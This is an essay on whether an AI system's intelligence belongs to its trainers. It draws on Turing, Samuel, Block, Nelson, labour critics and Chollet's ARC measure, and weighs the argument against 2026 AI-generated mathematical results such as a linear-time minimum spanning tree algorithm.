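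In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. If she meant that machines never do anything new, he replied, nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from what their teachers taught them. He also considered the possibility that she meant machines can't surprise anyone, and said they often surprised him. He thought people doubted this because they wrongly assumed that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. For example, a person can learn the rules of chess without learning whether White can always force a win, even though the rules determine the answer.

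Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He saw that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be very slow, because the number the teacher gives limits the information they carry. (InstructGPT's rankings had the same kind of limit.) He expected the teacher to know very little about what happened inside the pupil. Lovelace's description doesn't fit such a machine well. Anthropic's developers knew how to order a computer to adjust a model's parameters, but none of them knew how to order it to solve 3SUM in fewer than $n^2$ steps.

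### The program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener also completely rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. His main example was a checkers program that picked the move with the highest weighted total of factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. A simpler program would keep the weights fixed, but this one periodically recalculated them to best fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it played markedly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

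Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written that program, disagreed. In a reply in *Science* four months later, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. A program might one day change its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only after somebody had told it how.

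Samuel reported in 1959 that a checkers program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours. He had given it the rules, the aim of winning and a list of factors that might matter, without telling it how much each one mattered. He supplied everything that determined the weights, but he couldn't supply the weights themselves because he didn't know them. He put them in only in the sense that someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem, which doesn't require knowing any of the theorems.

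Samuel's principle works better as a rule about blame. Samuel (1981), commenting on another of Wiener's papers, still accepted that the dangers of computers come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", and he complained about people "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is a sensible view of responsibility, since a company that releases a harmful chatbot can't excuse itself by saying the chatbot learned the behaviour. But being responsible for a program doesn't limit the program's ability, and Samuel could lose to his own program even if he was responsible for every move it made.

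### A machine that recites

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose intelligence is plainly that of its programmers. They write out every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It could pass for a person for the whole hour, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it showed belonged to the programmers who had thought up the replies.

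His argument depends on the machine looking up its answers, not on people having built it. Anyone who wants to apply the argument to a language model therefore has to find out whether the model also looks up its answers.

A language model can't store a list of replies to every possible conversation. If there were only ten sensible next words at every point, an exchange of 100 words would have $10^{100}$ possible versions, while the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so it must construct most of its replies from something more general than a list.

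A model can store smaller things, though, and on some questions it looks like a small version of Block's machine. Karmim and colleagues' models almost never combined two facts about a person unless their training text had already combined them. But talkie wrote working code in a language newer than its training text. The same model may well recite one answer and work out the next, so it is probably a mistake to give a single verdict on language models.

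Unsolved problems make the cleanest test, because programmers can't store an answer they don't have. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. Her husband published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes she would have expected. She also thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

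If the model had only rearranged familiar ideas, a specialist should have recognised more of them. Moshkovitz was giving an impression after a few hours, and somebody may yet find that the strange code derives from earlier work. But her trouble reading the proof is also evidence that the idea wasn't the trainers', since it is hard to see how an idea can belong to trainers who don't yet understand it. Wiener had warned that people might understand what a machine had done only long after it finished.

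### Nelson's predictions

John Nelson stated a clear modern version of the attribution claim in a 2023 Scientific American essay, *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans*. He argues that a language model can't evaluate anything, so people have to do it for the model. He imagines training one on seven sentences about bears, three of which say that bears are secretly robots. The model would be more likely to call bears robots than anything else until somebody told it this was a bad answer. So when ChatGPT answers well, Nelson wants the user to thank the thousands or millions of people who wrote its training text and rated its replies.

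The bears are a fair analogy for a base model trained on nothing else. Nelson also claimed that such systems can't do certain specific things, and most of those claims now look wrong.

He wrote that language models can't reliably generate new knowledge. In July 2026 the same magazine published Howlett's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture holds that any network that stays connected no matter which single link is cut has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for half a century, and the model's proof was short. One success wouldn't make a model reliable, but OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on a single day that October.

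He also expected that a model would need extensive retraining whenever the common wisdom changed on a topic such as whether salt is bad for the heart. A chatbot that can search the web can read the new advice without retraining. By late 2026 models were also changing the common wisdom. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that multiplying two large square tables of numbers takes only slightly more than $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of rows. On November 24 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the true exponent is 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

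Nelson tested ChatGPT by asking it for the plots of well-known works. It did well on *The Lord of the Rings* but largely made up the plots of *The Pirates of Penzance* and *The Left Hand of Darkness*. He inferred that good source material isn't enough and that a model needs feedback on each subject. A simpler explanation is that people have written far more about *The Lord of the Rings*. Nelson's explanation was doubtful even in 2023, because InstructGPT had already learned to follow requests in French from feedback that contained hardly any French.

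Nelson's claim is now too general when applied to evaluating arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, access to a debate made GPT-5.2 a better judge but the small model Gemma-3-4B a much worse one, so his description still fits some systems.

Nelson's best prediction was that models would still need human workers to keep improving. R1-Zero improved a great deal without human ratings, yet Mercor's sales of human expertise were still growing fast in 2026. People also still have to check models' ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Nelson was therefore right that companies would go on relying on people. But this reliance doesn't settle whether a model's intelligence is really that of its trainers, since a surgeon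 also depends on nurses and on whoever wrote her textbooks.

### What companies owe their workers

Writers on hidden labour in AI support the attribution claim to different degrees. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, in *Ghost Work* (2019), describe an Uber driver who shaves off his beard and no longer matches his photograph on file. The company's software can't confirm that he is the same man, so within minutes a worker in India compares a new picture of him with the old one. The check looks automatic to the driver. The attribution claim is literally true in this case, because a person makes the judgement each time.

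A finished language model works without the people who trained it. The service can't tell who the driver is if the woman in India logs off and no one replaces her, but InstructGPT would have answered the next prompt just as well if all forty of its contractors had resigned on the day its training ended.

Antonio Casilli argues in *Waiting for Robots* (published in English in 2025) that human work of this kind is a permanent part of automation, because each new product needs new examples and checks. Mercor's growth fits that argument. But the argument is about the industry, and it could be true even if every model the industry produced were highly intelligent.

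In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford calls AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" and traces it to mines, power stations, poorly paid workers and the categories that people impose on data. Matteo Pasquinelli offers the most developed theory of this kind in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), where he argues that the design of intelligent machines imitates the organisation of human work more than it imitates the brain. Babbage's engines, for example, mechanised a method for dividing long calculations among many human clerks. Pasquinelli's history explains where machines get their skills, but it doesn't show that a machine can do only what the workers could do.

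These writers also argue that the people behind AI deserve recognition, decent conditions and better pay. That moral case is strong, but it doesn't depend on attributing the system's intelligence to those people. The Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of abuse for a content filter contributed almost nothing to ChatGPT's ability to reason, yet few people in its history had a better claim to fairer treatment. The people who wrote the web pages used in training contributed far more of the model's knowledge, mostly without knowing it, and whether companies owe them money is a question about consent and copyright.

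Tying raters' pay to how much of a model's intelligence came from them could hurt them. A company that trained its next model mainly with software tests could say it owed its raters very little because the model's ability came from elsewhere.

### Libraries, markets and agents

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans offer a more careful version of this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that these models are a new way for people to use what other people have recorded, in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and are not intelligent agents. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, but people don't consider the price itself intelligent.

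This view can explain why a model might outperform each of the people it learned from, which cruder versions of the attribution claim cannot. A market price, similarly, can reflect more than any single trader knows. The view also explains why a model's knowledge is so broad and why its mistakes so often resemble ours.

This account is less good at explaining a system that discovers something for itself. Gopnik has studied how young children learn by exploring, and in her other work she contrasts this with models that pass on what people already know. A good test would therefore put a model in an unfamiliar place with no instructions and nothing useful to look up. Such a test existed by 2026, and it came from a different attempt to define intelligence.

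### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, turned part of the attribution claim into something measurable. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills. His full formula has more terms, but it comes roughly to this:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\approx\; \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{skill}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\right]$$

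Priors are what a system has before it starts to learn, whether evolution or a programmer supplied it. Experience is what the system takes in while learning. Chollet measures both as information, counting only what is relevant to the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the priors and experience cover.

Suppose two systems become equally good at the same new game. Each starts with 100 units of relevant priors, but the first needs 100 units of experience and the second needs 9,900. If the game is equally far from what each has met before, the first scores 50 times as high, because its priors and experience total 200 units and the second's total 10,000. Text, demonstrations and ratings all count as experience, so heavy training lowers a system's score for the same skill. Chollet warned that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with unlimited data,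 which hides how well the system can generalise.

This is the best form of the attribution claim, since evidence could support it or count against it. But a low score for a system doesn't show that the intelligence came from its trainers. AlphaGo Zero needed far more games to reach its level than anyone plays in a lifetime, and a defender of the claim could reasonably call that inefficient. Nobody at DeepMind could play Go as well as it did, though, so its skill can't simply be attributed to their intelligence.

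#### The ARC tests

To measure this kind of efficiency, Chollet designed puzzles called ARC. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are of little use. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games require only very basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

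By December 2026 the best models could too, if they were allowed to keep their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard setup lets them keep only the notes they write. The scores below come from ARC Prize and from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

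Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%. The gap between the columns shows that a test of learning can easily become a test of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories.

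GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. Block's machine doesn't work this way, and it's hard to describe what GPT-6 Astra did as passing on what people have recorded, because nobody had recorded how to win these games for it to read.

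A developer can even get much of this without training a model on the test games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open Chinese model tries short series of moves and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Nelson had written that ChatGPT couldn't learn without people telling it how to interpret new material, and nobody did that here. But Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices that people made, so some of the credit clearly belongs to the engineer.

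#### What the scores leave out

Counting actions inside a game leaves out the player's earlier experience. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million by the age of 20. Even at the lower end of Lambert's range, 5 trillion tokens, a language model has read roughly 25,000 times as many words. Much of that text is irrelevant to a game about moving coloured blocks, and Chollet's formula should count only relevant experience, such as practice on similar games. Outsiders can't tell how much of that practice a model has had. So although Astra is better than most people at learning these games, its score doesn't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

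Small models give some idea of how different the ranking might look. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, with no human text. It solved 44% of the first version's public test puzzles but only 7% of the harder second version's. By December, according to Faisal, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had scored 35.69% on the second version. The winning system in that year's competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. If Chollet is right about what intelligence is, the 76-million-parameter model might be more intelligent than the winning system, because it solved about a third of the puzzles with almost no outside experience.

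Most people would find that a strange use of the word "intelligence". Someone choosing a doctor wants the one who diagnoses best, even if she took longer than her classmates to qualify. How efficiently she learns matters more when she meets a disease nobody has seen. Chollet's measure is useful for predicting how a system will cope with something new, but intelligence still ordinarily means ability.

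### People have teachers too

The usual reply to the attribution claim is that people also learn from others. A physician gets most of her knowledge from books and teachers, and nobody says that her diagnoses are really theirs. This shows that someone who learned from others can still be intelligent, but not that a language model is like the physician. It might be more like a tourist who reads a perfect Hungarian sentence from a phrasebook, where the knowledge of Hungarian really does belong to whoever wrote the phrasebook.

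The tourist's reply to the waiter will show whether the tourist knows Hungarian or is relying on a phrasebook. If the waiter says the fish is finished and offers duck, the phrasebook is probably no help, but someone who has learned Hungarian can reply. We can test a model the same way without deciding where its knowledge came from. The ARC games and the unsolved problems both test whether a model can respond when memorized answers are not enough.

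A second reply is that the origin of an ability doesn't settle what a system can do now. This is correct, and it answers most of the attribution claim if intelligence means ability. GPT-6 Astra can learn a new game regardless of who wrote its training text. But origins still matter for credit. A student who memorises a friend's essay can reproduce it in an exam, and the examiner will want to know who wrote it. A defender of the attribution claim can say that a model's discoveries are like the memorised essay, except that they are assembled from more people's work. That claim is easiest to judge by looking at a real discovery.

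### A case for every theory

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. Any method has to check each of the $m$ possible links at least once, so the number of steps must be at least proportional to $m$. Researchers had reached that speed in 1995 with a method that uses random choices. Without random choices, the best proven bound dated from 2000 and was larger by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about 4 for any network that could exist.

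*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (November 23, 2026), solved what Aaronson calls a huge problem that had been open for decades in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Moshkovitz had also spent about two years on this problem. Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

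Even people who design something by hand don't know everything that follows from what they put in. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved it was as fast as any that compares costs and makes no random choices, but they couldn't say how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, the 2002 method must have had the ideal speed all along, and nobody knew it for 24 years.

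Each view of attribution has to say who was intelligent here.

| View | Who was intelligent | What the view has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and Samuel | The people who built the model and gave it the problem | None of them knew how to order the solution |
| Block | The model, unless it found the answer in its training text | Nobody outside OpenAI can search that text |
| Nelson | The people who wrote and rated text, and the three who checked the proof | They checked the ideas after the model had produced them |
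| Farrell and colleagues | Generations of researchers, with the model as their library | The library did something that none of its readers had managed |
| Chollet | Unknown until someone counts the relevant training | Nobody has published such a count |

Block's position seems the most reasonable of these because it bases credit on what the model did. If somebody finds the algorithm in an old thesis, the credit should go to whoever wrote the thesis. Otherwise the model worked it out. Chollet could accept that and still ask how much training the model needed.

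Other theorists already divide the credit idea by idea. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) refutes a conjecture about shortening routes through a network. It reports that GPT-6 Astra found the refutation with very little help, in a complicated form, and that the human researchers then turned it into a general method, mainly by discussing it among themselves. Given that method, Astra chose the functions for a stronger result. Humans came up with the ideas for two extensions, and AI wrote the first proof of one of them. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found the first versions of an algorithm and a hardness result. The human authors simplified both, checked them and took "full responsibility" for them.

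These statements would make no sense if every idea a model has belonged to its trainers. But they depend on what the researchers chose to disclose, and people might overstate or understate the model's part. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. That is true of much of this work, and choosing a good problem is a real intellectual contribution. But Khanna, Putterman and Song say they supplied hardly any strategy.

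Sometimes the question is whether an AI system's result came from one particular person's work. When OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that the company had taken up his approach after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, uses the affair to ask what counts as an AI discovery. Mathematicians had priority disputes like this long before computers, and records of who saw what could settle this one, though not the broader question of whether everyone who ever wrote about fluids should share the credit.

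The general claim implies that people don't have ideas of their own either, which its defenders rarely mention. Khanna, Putterman and Song learned their subject from much the same papers as Astra did. If Astra's idea belongs to the people who wrote those papers because Astra learned from them, so does every idea the three researchers have ever had, and so on back through the writers' own teachers until nobody has had an idea at all. To avoid this, a defender has to name some other difference between Astra and a person, such as consciousness, a wish to know the answer or the ability to learn from far fewer examples. Any of these might matter a great deal, but none is about who did the training.
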